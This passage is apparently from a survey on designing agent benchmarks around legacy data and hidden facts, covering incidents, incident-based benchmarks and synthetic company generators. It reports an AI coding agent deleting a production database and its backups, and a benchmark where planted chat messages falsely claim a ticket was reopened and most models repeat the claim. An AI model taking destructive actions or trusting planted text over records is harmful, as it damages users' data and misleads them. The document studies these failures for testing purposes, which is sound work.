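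The wiki story comes from Amazon itself and is plausible, but neither side has published the wiki page, the advice or the engineer's change. A test builder therefore can't list the evidence that was available beforehand or describe a safe action. The incident supplies only a pattern, in which a person trusts advice that a tool derived from an old page, and controlled tests of outdated documents can study that pattern better. The incident can still help in designing those tests. The tool *inferred* the advice, so the page may never have stated it, and a test that only requires the agent to reject one false sentence could be easier than the real situation.

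### Failures that did not involve AI

Official inquiries into older failures are often more detailed than company blog posts because investigators can examine internal records. Many of these failures also have the same structure as a legacy test.

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software traded out of control for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm traces the loss to Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in the program that sent its orders. In 2005, Knight moved the code that notified Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012, its engineers wrote a new function and reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then installed the new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth,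 the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when they were complete.

This incident yields two tests. In the first, an agent writes the new function and must discover that old code still reads the flag. In the second, it must stop the runaway trading. Knight's engineers tried to do this by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, but the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is usually sensible, but here it made things worse because of code left over from 2003.

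Hochstein (2026) predicts in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will one day try to repair a complex failure, make it worse and leave people to deal with both problems. A builder can use the Knight incident to test for this without waiting for an AI agent to cause a similar one.

A rare data value caused the UK's air traffic control system to fail on 28 August 2023. A flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris passed two navigation points with the same code, DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France. The software confused the two and could not identify which part of the route was in UK airspace. It shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong data, and the backup system received the same plan and also shut down. The Civil Aviation Authority's independent review (2024) found that the failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers.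 NATS, which runs the system, said in its preliminary report that the software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this happening.

The latent condition was the assumption that each code identifies only one point within a route. An agent could find evidence against this assumption by searching the list of navigation points for repeated codes. A fair test would ask the agent to write or review the program that reads flight plans, and the grader would then run the program on a plan like this one. A safe program would set aside the faulty plan and continue with the rest.

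The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in June 1996. The inquiry board found that its guidance software included a calculation carried over from Ariane 4, which served no purpose after lift-off on the new rocket. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so one value became too large for the space reserved for it. The engineers had protected some values against this and deliberately left others unprotected, but the board found no justification for the choice in the source code. An agent reviewing that code could not have recovered their reasons, but it could have found the danger by comparing the new rocket's planned flight with the largest number the software could store. A test should therefore require the agent to judge whether the code is safe for the new rocket, not to explain why the engineers wrote it that way.

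### Benchmarks based on incidents

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Each of the eight models tested receives an incident's title and a short summary of the symptoms, then predicts the root cause and how the engineers fixed it. The main scores measure how closely a model's wording resembles the original report, which turned out to be a poor measure of correctness. In one incident, a configuration change to a load balancer had stopped users from uploading files. One model gave the cause as "the backend service, API, or database" and still received high scores.

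The researchers therefore checked the answers of GPT-4.1 and two small open models by hand. Of 375 root causes, 99 (26.4%) were correct, and only seven of those matched the original precisely. Of 375 fixes, 97 were correct. Newer models might do better than these three.

The questions may also contribute to the low scores. In one incident summary, the only information is that Gmail delivered email late around the world. The correct answer is that a configuration change affected how Gmail manages traffic, which nobody could infer from the summary, although many people could guess it. In 16 of the 276 root-cause answers marked wrong, the model declined to answer because it lacked evidence, which may have been the best response. CloudIR-Bench includes real failures but gives the model no system to investigate.

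In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) set up systems for agents to investigate and caused the failures themselves. They ran two demonstration applications, a shop with 11 services and a train ticket system with 41, and introduced 57 types of fault taken from technical documentation, developer forums and earlier research. After confirming that a fault had the intended effect, they recorded the output of 12 diagnostic tools. An agent that later uses one of these tools receives the recorded output. They rejected 46 of the 800 planned cases because the symptoms were unstable or impossible to diagnose, which left 754.

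An agent has to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. Among 11 models, GLM-5.1 did best on the shop with 78% correct, and GPT-5 did best on the ticket system with 68%. Most models failed on the ticket system's hardest faults. GPT-5 solved none of them, and the best model solved 29%.

The researchers also listed the facts an agent should establish to justify a diagnosis, and accepted different ways of finding them. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without establishing all of these facts in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases. To check whether the lists were too strict, the researchers read 100 such runs from three models. In 95 of them, the agent had stopped too early, often after seeing a revealing error message.

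With the same model, GLM-5.1, a simple agent program collected complete evidence in 38% of the ticket cases, while OpenAI's Codex did so in 81%. The share of correct diagnoses rose less, from 55% to 67%. A test of legacy conditions could use similar lists of evidence to distinguish an agent that checked the state file from one that chose a safe command by chance.

The recording method also gives every agent exactly the same incident. When testers recreate a fault for each run, its severity can vary, and one agent may get an easier version. But recorded answers cannot show what happens after an agent deletes something, so the DataTalks.Club test needs a working copy. Wang and colleagues also exclude faults that require evidence from long before the incident. Their benchmark would leave out an exception made in 2019 if understanding it required records from that year.

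### Biases in incident reports

Hindsight affects what a report contains as well as how obvious the clues seem. Tran and colleagues had to remove summary sentences that gave away the cause or the fix. Two people labelled each report independently, and their agreement on the summary, cause and fix was very high for the Microsoft and Google reports but only moderate to good for GitHub and Atlassian (0.63 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Those two companies supplied 573 of the 950 reports, so some clues written in hindsight may remain.

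Published incidents also tend to be severe or unusual, and companies differ in what they disclose. Tran and colleagues found only 17 detailed reports from AWS but kept 429 from Atlassian after filtering. The difference reflects publishing habits more than failure rates. Tests drawn from famous disasters will include many deletions, so it is especially important that an agent cannot pass by doing nothing.

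Incident reports mostly leave out near misses. Grigorev avoided a larger mess when he saw the long list of new resources and cancelled the command. If the evening had ended there, he probably would not have written about it, although the missing state file would have made an equally good test. People also don't usually publish an account of an agent that read the old state file and left the live platform alone. Incident reports therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. An organisation that builds tests for its own use can ask its staff about cancelled commands and last-minute corrections, which are probably more common than disasters and less embarrassing to discuss.

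People who write incident reports often have something to gain or lose. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account, and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's own tools for agents. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has an interest in blaming incidents on something else. The newsletter Last Week in AWS accused it of sacrificing its engineers' reputations over an earlier incident to avoid admitting that its AI tool might have played a part. The safest facts to use in a test are those that opposing parties agree on. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but they agree on the command, the token's broad access and the lack of any delay.

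Third-party summaries can introduce new errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents with AI-generated descriptions. One entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, describes significant data loss but leaves out the recovery and the legacy endpoint. Another, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), states as fact that AI-assisted code caused outages and that AWS was affected, both of which Amazon denies. Such databases are useful for finding incidents, but builders should work from first-hand accounts.

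Finally, the report may have been in the model's training data. Tran and colleagues consider it unlikely that memorisation explains most of their results, because the scores were so low, though they do not rule it out. Low scores are weak evidence against it, since some of the correct answers could still have been memorised. The risk is greater for the Knight Capital incident, which writers on software have retold for more than a decade. A model could recognise the incident from the reused flag and eight servers, then report what happened without investigating.

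Using only incidents from after a model's training data ends would avoid this, but such tests do not stay new for long. A builder can also move an incident to a different setting. In the shop, Power Peg could become an abandoned discount function, and the eighth trading server could become a checkout server that missed an update. Comparing a model's results on the original and disguised versions would roughly measure how much recognition helps. The disguised version needs orders, customers and code changes that fit the new story, going back to the year the shop stopped using the discount.

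## Generating a company's data together with its past

Like a disguised Knight Capital incident, the shop's forty old account numbers need a consistent past. If a builder adds forty rows to a finished customer table, the payments table will contain no payments under the old numbers, and an agent that checks it will conclude that the rows are safe to delete. The builder has to generate the rows and the related records in other tables from the same invented event.

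### Three ways to make messy data

The simplest method is to take clean data and add errors to it, as the Data Agent Benchmark did. The clean copy then serves as the answer key. BART, a standard program for this, adds errors by fixed rules, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* that these errors rarely resemble real ones. It might turn the film title "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX", or a running time of "142 min" into "142 mix". Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning or Recalling?* that 508 of the 509 errors in Hospital, a table researchers often use to test data-cleaning programs, consist of an x in place of another character. An agent can find nearly all of them by looking for odd x's, without knowing the table's history.

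To get more plausible errors, Liu and colleagues trained a language model on 12 real datasets. It produces errors such as a running time of "521 min", and error-detection programs do about as well on its errors as on real ones. But nothing in the table's past caused these errors either. By contrast, Movies, another standard table, combines records from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, and 190 of its rows have values from one site where the other site's should be. The row for *American Ultra*, for example, has the Rotten Tomatoes identifier "american_ultra" instead of IMDb's "tt3316948". An agent that works out what happened to one of these rows can look for the same thing in the rest.

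A builder can also have a program or a language model write all the tables directly in their final state. This requires no clean original, but the generator has to get every trace of every past event right at once. For the shop, it would have to give forty customers two rows each, restrict the old number format to accounts from 2019 or earlier, and send the right monthly payments to the right numbers. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue in *SynthCorp* that this approach breaks down as the number of tables grows. It also leaves no record of why the data looks as it does, so somebody has to work out the answer keys from the tables, which is how many of BIRD's keys went wrong.

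The remaining method is to simulate the events in order. The program creates customers with old account numbers, changes the billing system on a set date, makes the exception for forty of them and then continues generating payments. The traces agree because one event produced them all, and the program's record of that event supplies the answer key. The difficulty is specifying the events. Google's SynthCorp uses a language model for most of that work and ordinary code to check the result.

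### SynthCorp, step by step

SynthCorp produces a *data estate*, Zhang and colleagues' term for a set of databases, a store of documents such as memos and meeting notes, and a catalogue that describes the tables and defines business terms, often incompletely. Their running example is a coffee shop over 14 days.

The builder describes the business briefly and chooses which complications the data should contain. A language model then proposes *event types*. Routine events, such as a day's sales, fill the tables, and disruption events, such as a policy change, complicate them. The coffee shop has daily sales, a menu upgrade on Day 3 and a new rule about free staff drinks on Day 10.

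Each event type has parameters such as opening hours, a rule for how often it recurs, and limits on when it can happen relative to other events. It also has a hint about what an analyst would need to know to query the affected data. The model checks the list for contradictions. For example, if the menu upgrade came before the first sale, every sale would have the same columns and there would be nothing to test. The builder answers questions about details, such as how the till marks a cancelled order, and can edit the events before any data exists.

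SynthCorp next compiles each event type into a short program built from a set of twelve basic operations, or *simulation primitives*. Five of them call a language model, for instance to design a table or write a document. The other seven draw random samples, add rows, run queries, alter tables, read documents, repeat steps or delay them. Each operation does one thing and declares what it reads and writes, so the compiler can find many mistakes before anything runs. For example, it rejects a program that makes up a customer number for a sale instead of taking one from the customer table.

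The operation that alters tables matters most for legacy data, because it saves a copy of the old table before changing it. In the coffee shop, the menu upgrade copies the existing sales into a table called "transactions_v1" and adds a "milk_choice" column to the live table. The column stays empty for sales before Day 3, because nobody recorded milk choices then. The same event produces a memo about the new menu.

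A language model proposes a time for each event on a virtual calendar, and a solver moves any time that breaks a constraint to the nearest permitted one. SynthCorp then checks the calendar against the changing table layouts and rejects it if a query would read a column that does not exist yet. Once the calendar passes, the events run in order under a virtual clock, which gives each row, memo and frozen table the right date.

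Every operation also adds an entry to the *simulation log*, the generator's record, hidden from agents, of the events that shaped the environment. Each entry lists the event, the virtual time, the inputs, the outputs and whether the operation succeeded. When an operation adds many rows at once, the log includes only how many there were and the rules that generated them.

The last stage produces tasks and their answer keys. Suppose the coffee shop sells 100 drinks a day for 14 days, and 300 of the 1,400 sales are recorded as containing oat milk. If a manager asks what share of drinks are made with oat milk, an agent that divides by all 1,400 sales gets 21%. The right answer is 25%, because oat milk could only be recorded from Day 3 onwards, which leaves 1,200 sales. The log contains the date of the change, so SynthCorp can select the sales that belong in the calculation. The marketing-consent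 column in the online shop presents the same kind of problem.

A language model drafts each question and a query that computes the answer key, using hints and patterns that a program finds in the log and the data. The question must not name the tables, and the evidence for the answer must be in the tables, documents or catalogue. Several models then write their own queries. If the results differ, the models generate arguments for their queries, citing the log, and another model judges them for up to five rounds. If both readings of the question are valid, the models make it more precise. In one case, the answer differed by 24 to 35 cents depending on whether sales tax was rounded on each receipt or only on the total.

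A separate audit checks each key against the log. One of its tests adds made-up rows to a frozen copy of a table. If the key changes, the query was reading that copy, and SynthCorp discards the task. Like BIRD, SynthCorp excludes questions whose correct answer is an empty result.

A builder can request five kinds of complication, which Zhang and colleagues call complexity dimensions:

| Dimension | What it adds to the data | Example |
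|---|---|---|
| Business glossary | Terms and codes whose meaning is not in the table | Status code 4 at the till means a cancelled order |
| Implicit business rules | Rules that a document states but the database does not enforce | Revenue excludes sales at the staff discount |
| Multi-granularity | Summaries next to the individual records | Daily totals for each till |
| Table redundancy | Frozen or duplicate copies next to the table in use | An auditor's copy |
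| Schema drift | Layout changes that leave older rows incomplete | The milk column |

However, most of SynthCorp's history is well documented. About 91% of the facts that its tasks require name the exact table, column or code, and 93% of the documents include fragments of SQL, so an agent that finds the right memo has little left to infer. To test undocumented history, a builder would have to delete the memo and check whether the remaining evidence is enough. It probably is for the milk column, since no earlier sale has a value there and the frozen table dates from the same day. The evidence for the staff drinks may be too thin, because an agent would see prices of $0 from Day 10 onwards but could not tell staff drinks from a promotion unless another table recorded who received them.

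### What SynthCorp produced

Zhang and colleagues generated seven data estates with 256 tasks. The table's last column gives the share of runs that Claude Opus 5.5 got right when it could open the databases and documents as files.

| Data estate | Days | Tables | Tasks | A condition in the data | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail-10 | 14 | 33 | 37 | The coffee shop's milk column | 94.6% |
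| Retail-100 | 14 | 272 | 31 | The same column, in a shop with 14 back-office systems | 81.7% |
| Retail-1000 | 28 | about 1,400 | 62 | A chain that bought a competitor and never merged its till data | 87.6% |
| Music store | 60 | 11 | 28 | Test purchases that do not count as revenue | 94.0% |
| Banking | 120 | 25 | 26 | A factory closure that pushes loans into arrears | 87.2% |
| Logistics | 30 | 60 | 19 | A copy of the bank transactions that stops updating on Day 18 | 86.0% |
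| Insurance | 120 | 126 | 53 | Two columns added on Day 48, empty for older vehicles | 89.3% |

Code checked the estates for nine kinds of mechanical error, such as a sale that refers to a customer who does not exist. The six smaller estates had none. In Retail-1000, 33 of about 15,700 operations failed (0.2%), and 28 of those failures came from one update that failed every day. Queries that read from empty tables left other tables empty, so 34 of about 1,000 tables that should have received data had none.

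Errors of meaning were more common. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the programs with the event descriptions and found that the programs broke 12.7% of the required relationships between columns or rows (6.2% in the six smaller estates). For example, a program might draw two related values independently. In Retail-1000, 7.1% of operations contradicted their own instructions or inputs, mostly by generating documents with figures, codes or columns that did not match the database. Size may not be the only reason that Retail-1000 did worse, because Zhang and colleagues generated it with Gemini 3.8 Flash and the others with Gemini 4 Argon.

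Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the keys, because the key queries run on the finished database and the audit compares them with the log. But the errors can still mislead an agent. If a generated report cites a status code that never appears in the data, the agent may spend its effort trying to explain a contradiction that no simulated event caused.

Increasing the scale also takes more time and more calls to a language model. Compiling and running Retail-10 took 27 minutes and 96 calls, while Retail-1000 took more than 11 hours and about 2,900 calls.

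With access to the files, Opus 5.5 solved 88.8% of the tasks on average, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 77.7% and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a much smaller model, 47.1%. More than half of the failures of Opus and DeepSeek were only differences in format, such as giving a name where the answer key had an identifier. If those count as correct, Opus reaches 94% and DeepSeek 90%. The real failures included missing a second rule after finding the first, and adding up a table of five-minute sensor readings instead of using the company's official daily count.

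Opus and DeepSeek each failed a Retail-1000 question about a past date in all 12 runs. The question required eight figures as of 21 August 2026, including the number of customers in the Bronze tier of the loyalty scheme. On 26 August, a simulated event reassigned the tiers and overwrote the old ones, but a separate history table still had each customer's earlier tier with its start and end dates. The correct number was 826. Opus had three runs at each of four levels of access to the data, and in every run it counted the current tiers and answered 880. It got the other seven figures right every time. The history table appeared in its search results in two runs, but Opus never queried the table.

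The draft key contained the same mistake. It changed only because one of the models checking it found the event of 26 August in the log. Without the log, the agents' wrong number would have matched the key. This case shows that language models can write an error into a key and then reproduce it. The log is therefore much better evidence that a key is correct than the 90% to 94% agreement between strong agents and the keys, which Zhang and colleagues take as confirmation.

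One question is not enough to establish how often agents overlook past states. Opus did well on the hardest tasks in general, scoring 91% with search tools on the 11 Retail-1000 questions that combined several rules. It is still worth building more tests for overlooked past states, because companies routinely overwrite values in their data.

### Era by Eon and the use of a seed

Other generators rely less on a language model. Eon, a data company, builds fictional companies entirely with code. The code takes an industry, a size, a business model, a list of software products and a *seed*, the number that fixes the generator's random choices. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an *entity graph*. It contains the company's employees, customers, sales, support tickets, calls and documents. Simulated versions of products such as Salesforce and Zendesk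 each show part of this graph, so a customer in the sales system is the same customer in the support system.

The graph includes some of the leftover data that real companies have. Records stay in the names of the employees who created them, even after those employees leave. Duplicate customers appear only in the sales system, because that is where people create them by mistyping a name.

The company also exists in three states. Day 0 is empty, Day 1 contains the full history, and Day 2 adds one more day of changes. Code recomputes the keys for each state, which can expose an agent that gives an outdated answer.

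The same seed always gives the same company, and each part of the generator has its own stream of random numbers, so changing one part does not affect the others. A builder could therefore make a clean control by generating a company twice, with and without one legacy condition, and everything else would be identical. This is harder with SynthCorp, which calls a language model as it runs and may write a different memo each time.

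Much of the fictional company's past in Era by Eon comes from statistics rather than particular events. The generator draws each employee's hire date from a realistic distribution, but it doesn't simulate an employee deciding to keep forty old account numbers. Gruenbaum and colleagues also describe databases that the company built for its own use. A language model designs their tables once, and code fills them, adding rows that satisfy all of a question's conditions and near misses that fail exactly one. The last step damages the finished snapshot by adding inconsistent capitals and placeholder text.

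*Era by Eon* (2026), the group's later work on hidden facts, also adds a clue after the company's data has been generated, such as a remark at the end of a recorded call that nothing earlier in the call leads up to. An agent might learn to spot such additions, much as it could find Argo-Bench's planted refunds with one query.

A fact in the graph also counts as evidence only if agents can see it through their tools. One early question required matching calls to customers through an internal number. The code that computed the answer key could use that number, but the simulated call system did not show it to agents, who had only email addresses to match on. A check that reads every audited fact back through the agents' tools found the problem.

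The first test gave nine models 33 questions about one small company, three times each. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, answering 76.8% correctly, and GPT-5.4 mini did worst, at 42.4%. Only three of the 36 pairs of models had clearly different scores. The questions included all the definitions they relied on, so the scores mostly reflect searching and arithmetic. All the runs used the same frozen data, so there are no results yet for agents that work from one day to the next.

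### Facts from code, prose from a model

A company's past is also recorded in its emails, chats and meeting notes, which are hard to write convincingly with templates. Language models write them well but may get the facts wrong. In *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), code determines what happens and a language model only puts it into words.

OrgForge simulates a company day by day. Each morning, a language model proposes activities for each department, and code rejects those that do not fit the state of the company, such as a celebration while its systems are failing. Code then carries out the remaining activities and records each significant action in a log. Before the model writes a document about an incident, it receives the recorded facts, such as the cause, and its text cannot change them. For example, if the model praises a code change in a review but selects "changes requested" in a separate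 field, OrgForge sends the change back.

OrgForge also simulates the loss of knowledge. When an engineer leaves, its code first reassigns any open incident, then marks the systems that only this person understood as having no owner. It tracks what percentage of each system the company has documented and raises the figure when somebody writes about that system. The reference run covers 60 days and 41 employees, four of whom leave. Another person left 639 days before the simulation began, so the run starts with systems that have had no owner since then. About 70% of the decisions people make in video calls appear only in the transcript.

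The log also makes the absence of a message informative. Customers write only when the state of the simulation gives them a reason to, and OrgForge records the emails that staff fail to act on. A tester can therefore ask which customers were affected by an outage but did not complain, which is hard to establish from a real company's archive.

To measure whether the documents match the facts, Flynt compared OrgForge with two simpler methods on ten incidents. In both, a language model wrote five documents from a short description of the incident. It either saw the documents it had already written or wrote each one separately. The fidelity score runs from 0 to 1 and combines three measures:

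- whether the documents mention the right people and identifiers (35% of the score)
- whether their text implies the recorded facts, as judged by a small language model (45%)
- whether their numbers are within 15% of the recorded ones (20%)

OrgForge scored 0.996, about 0.46 higher than the simpler methods, which scored 0.540 and 0.532. Showing the model its earlier documents made the documents agree with each other more (0.85 against 0.65) but barely changed their fidelity. Flynt concludes that a model which invents a fact early will repeat it consistently. For a test builder this is worse than random error, because several documents that agree on a false fact look like strong evidence for it.

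The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Flynt scored OrgForge's documents against the log entry that opened the incident, but scored the other methods' documents against the description they were written from, so the methods did not have to reproduce the same facts. Omitting a fact lowers the score, as does getting it wrong, but a document that contains every recorded fact plus an invented one can still score close to 1. OrgForge also tells the model that the company has had legacy systems for years before the first day, so the model could easily mention an old system that no event in the log created.

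Microsoft Research's *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model decide more of the facts and tries to settle them early. The model expands a short document, such as a newsletter, into projects, tasks and then a diary of each working day. The diaries become the hidden source of truth. The model writes the questions and answers from them and only then writes the emails, which may add detail but must not change an answer. Some threads contain a mistake that a later email corrects, so an agent has to read to the end.

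Even the best models made errors that took repeated checks to remove, such as describing an event before it happened, which Sutradhar and colleagues call "future leaks". They produced four sets of 127 to 181 emails, and the two agents they tested, both running GPT-5.4, scored below 0.80 on every set. Because models wrote the facts, performed many of the checks and graded the answers, it's hard to know how many mistakes remain.

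### Simulating the shop

All of these generators are limited to what a person or model came up with. SynthCorp draws its disruptions from a library of known patterns. Its routine events also create difficulties that nobody requested, which account for about 40% of its complicated tasks, but these are mostly familiar ones such as status codes and dated copies. SynthCorp would be unlikely to produce Knight Capital's reused flag unless a builder asked for it. Postmortems help by supplying events that a builder might not imagine.

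The choice of generator also affects which businesses a builder can simulate. OrgForge's code treats all work as either engineering or something else, and every incident as a technical failure. Flynt says a legal or medical version would need new kinds of incident and review. SynthCorp can produce events for an insurer or a bank from a description, but a language model then makes more of the decisions, and someone has to check them.

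For the online shop, a small program is probably enough, because the important events are few and simple:

1. Create customers with old account numbers, and have a few of them sign up twice.
2. In 2019, give every customer a new number.
3. For forty customers, keep a second row with the old number.
4. Generate monthly payments up to the day of the test, with those forty still paying under their old numbers.
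5. Have the engineer and her two colleagues leave, without writing a memo.

The log then lists the forty rows to keep and the real duplicates to delete. For the clean control, the builder runs the program again with the same seed but without the exception, so the forty customers have one row each and pay under their new numbers.

SynthCorp's longest simulation covers 120 days, whereas this history runs for more than seven years. The builder can save effort by generating most of those years in little detail, but the payments should not stop early. If the last payment to an old number is from 2020, an agent has good reason to think the account is no longer in use, and the test would penalise it for a sensible decision.

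## Hiding a fact while keeping one exact answer

The shop's simulation log lists the forty rows that must stay, but the agent never sees the log. The test is fair only if the agent can reach the same answer from the payments table, and a program can grade it only if no other answer is defensible. Researchers at Eon tried to meet both requirements in a September 2026 study of hidden facts, which added eight questions to their earlier benchmark. The study used Eon's own simulated companies, which Eon offers to people who build and test agents, so the company benefits if agents turn out to need more testing. That is a good reason to look at how the questions work before the scores.

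### Three properties and four conditions

In the Eon study, a hidden fact is one that no question or document states but that other data implies. The record that seems to contain it shows something else. This misleading record makes the test much harder, because an agent that misses the evidence finds a plausible wrong answer instead of no answer.

A question about a hidden fact also has to meet four conditions:

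1. The agent can reach all the evidence through its tools.
2. The evidence supports exactly one answer.
3. The obvious answer, which the agent gets by reading the most relevant-looking record, is wrong.
4. The question specifies the exact form of the answer, such as a whole number or a month written as 2023-12.

Suppose 300 rows in the shop's customer table look like duplicates, including the forty with old account numbers. The manager asks exactly how many of the 300 the shop can delete. The right answer is 260, because the forty must be kept, but an agent that misses this would answer 300. If three of the forty customers had stopped paying in 2024, an agent could defend either 260 or 263, and the builder would have to change the data or drop the question.

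An exact question can also give too much away. Four of Eon's eight questions contain the word "actually", as in what credit a customer is "actually owed". A manager who trusted the contract would not phrase it that way. Another question, the easiest of the eight, asks which of a customer's contacts has left, so the agent knows that someone has.

### The service-credit question

Each question comes from a *template*, a piece of code that can produce the same kind of question for any large enough company that Eon generates. The service-credit template produces questions about what discount a customer is owed for poor service.

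The generator first builds the whole company. One of its 250 customers is Dovewood Analytics, whose contract runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024. Dovewood has opened eleven support tickets. Four are urgent and fall in four different months, starting in December 2023. The credit field on its contract is 0, and none of its 23 recorded calls mentions a credit. The template then does the following:

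1. It finds the contracts whose customers opened urgent tickets in at least two different months of the term. It sorts them in a fixed order and takes the first, which is Dovewood's.
2. It works out a credit and writes it to a file that no agent can read. The contract still shows 0.
3. It takes Dovewood's last call before the contract ends, on 22 August 2024, and adds a remark to the end of the transcript. In it, an employee called Ana Dalewick promises five percentage points off for every month of the term with an urgent ticket, up to fifteen, starting with the first such month. She admits that this is "not in the contract paperwork yet".
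4. It recomputes the answer from the data that agents can see. If the result differs from the file, if the customer has more than one contract, or if the credit field is not 0, the benchmark drops the question.

The agent has to combine the contract in Salesforce (the sales system), the call in Gong (which stores recordings and transcripts) and the tickets in Zendesk (the support system). The remark contains the rule but none of Dovewood's results, so the agent can't simply copy an answer from it. The calculation is:

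- Credit: 4 months × 5 points = 20 points, which the cap reduces to 15%.
- Start: December 2023, the first month with an urgent ticket.
- Duration: ten months, from December 2023 to September 2024.

All three values must match the key. The key counts September 2024 as a full month in the duration, although the contract ends on the 19th, and "months covered" could also mean the four months with urgent tickets. A fair question has to be worded exactly enough to rule out both nine and four as durations.

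The cap also makes the percentage a weak check. An agent that wrongly counts all eleven tickets gets 55 points, which the cap also reduces to 15%. Only the start date or the duration could expose the mistake. When the researchers regenerated the company with a different seed, the template's customer was Swinburn Holdings, and the answer was again 15% from December 2023, this time for thirteen months. A customer with three urgent tickets in two months would make a better test, since counting months gives 10% and counting tickets gives 15%.

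Gruenbaum and colleagues checked the internal databases in the earlier benchmark for this kind of weakness by running deliberately careless programs on every question. One program ignored a condition, for example, and another read only one table when the question needed two. If a careless program got the right answer, the question needed different data or had to be replaced. They also looked for ties, questions whose wording contained the answer, and averages without a stated tolerance for rounding. Running similar programs on each value of the service-credit key would have revealed the problem with the cap.

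### Where the evidence is

The eight templates hide the evidence in three ways. In four, the evidence is a remark on a recorded call, as with the service credit. In three, several records seem to answer the question, and the agent has to work out which one the company relies on. The last uses an old report whose figures follow rules the report does not explain. The table lists all eight, with the number of correct answers in 36 runs.

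| Question | What misleads the agent | Evidence for the right answer | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which contact has left the customer, and when? | The sales system still shows recent activity for the person | A remark on a call that a regular participant has left | 21 |
| Why did the customer drop an expansion? | The sales system gives another reason | The customer blames an outage on a call | 13 |
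| What is a salesperson's committed pipeline today? | An old report gives an outdated total | The report's rows, from which the agent can infer the rules | 12 |
| Which planned feature was a lost deal waiting for? | The sales system gives another reason for the loss | A remark that points to the engineer who handled most of the customer's bugs | 10 |
| What service credit is the customer owed? | The contract shows 0 | The promise on a call | 10 |
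| Which amount for a deal is in the forecast? | Two sales systems show different amounts | A field in one system that names the other as the system of record | 7 |
| Which renewal proposal did the customer sign? | Several versions are on file | Only one version's price was still valid on the day of signing | 1 |
| Which engineer has the most open roadmap stories? | An old project still contains planned work | The old project stopped changing on a particular day | 0 |

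The template has to add something to the company only for the four questions with a remark, because the generator has already produced the evidence for the other four. An agent therefore can't find the answer by looking for text that seems out of place.

The *committed pipeline* in the third row is the value of sales a salesperson can count on. The old report lists one salesperson's deals with a committed amount for each. If a $60,000 deal at the proposal stage appears as $30,000, the agent might infer that proposals count for half, check this against the other rows and apply it to today's deals. Two rules could fit the old report equally well but give different totals today, so a builder should test the plausible alternatives against the report and drop the question if more than one fits. The rows here seem to have been clear enough, because the two strongest models found the right total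 and number of deals in all twelve of their runs.

### When a remark should outweigh a record

In all four call questions, the remark is right and the record is wrong or incomplete. An agent could do well by always believing the remark over the record, which would be a dangerous habit.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a later benchmark from the same company that tests the reverse. In one task, a user asks for the status of a support ticket and tells the agent to check two chat channels for updates first. Zendesk lists the ticket as solved, but the researchers planted messages in both channels falsely claiming that it had been reopened. Of the 19 models, 16 followed the messages, and 47 of the 57 runs reported the ticket as open. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all three of its runs, even though it noted in one that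 Zendesk still showed the ticket as solved. Claude Opus 5.5 was not misled in any run, and in one it pointed out that the ticket's history contained no reopening.

A record is good evidence against a remark only if the record would have changed had the remark been true. Zendesk keeps a history of each ticket, so a reopening should appear there. But a contract field does not change when somebody makes a promise on a call, so the 0 is weak evidence against Dalewick's promise.

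Who makes a claim also matters. In another of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, a customer writes in a ticket that the company has approved a 20% credit, but staff have recorded in a linked issue that the customer is not eligible. The customer has no authority to approve credits. The task has a *safe twin*, a version that looks the same except that staff did approve the credit, so an agent can't pass both by rejecting every such claim. A hidden-fact test could add a similar twin of the service-credit question, in which the contract is right and the remark is only a customer's demand.

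The service-credit key also depends on authority, because it assumes that Dalewick's promise binds the company. A real finance department might say that the company owes nothing until somebody changes the contract. Asking what credit she had offered would make the question easier to defend, but it would also tell the agent to look for an offer.

### Results

The researchers tested six models in two agent programs, which makes 12 agents. LangGraph lets the model write and run code, while Eon's own program does not. Each agent answered each question three times, for 24 runs per agent and 288 in total. An answer counted as correct only if every value matched the key, and declining to answer counted as wrong because every question has an answer.

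For comparison, the last column of the table shows scores on 27 questions from the earlier benchmark, which state all the rules an agent needs. Agents answered each question once.

| Model | Hidden facts, without code (of 24) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) | Stated rules, with code (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 6 | 25 |
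| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top four models score almost the same when the rules are stated, but their scores differ widely on hidden facts. Claude Sonnet 5 matches Claude Fable 5.1 on the stated rules but gets fewer than half as many hidden-fact runs right with the same program. With so few runs per agent, small differences such as 13 against 12 mean little, but the gap between the top two models and the rest is large.

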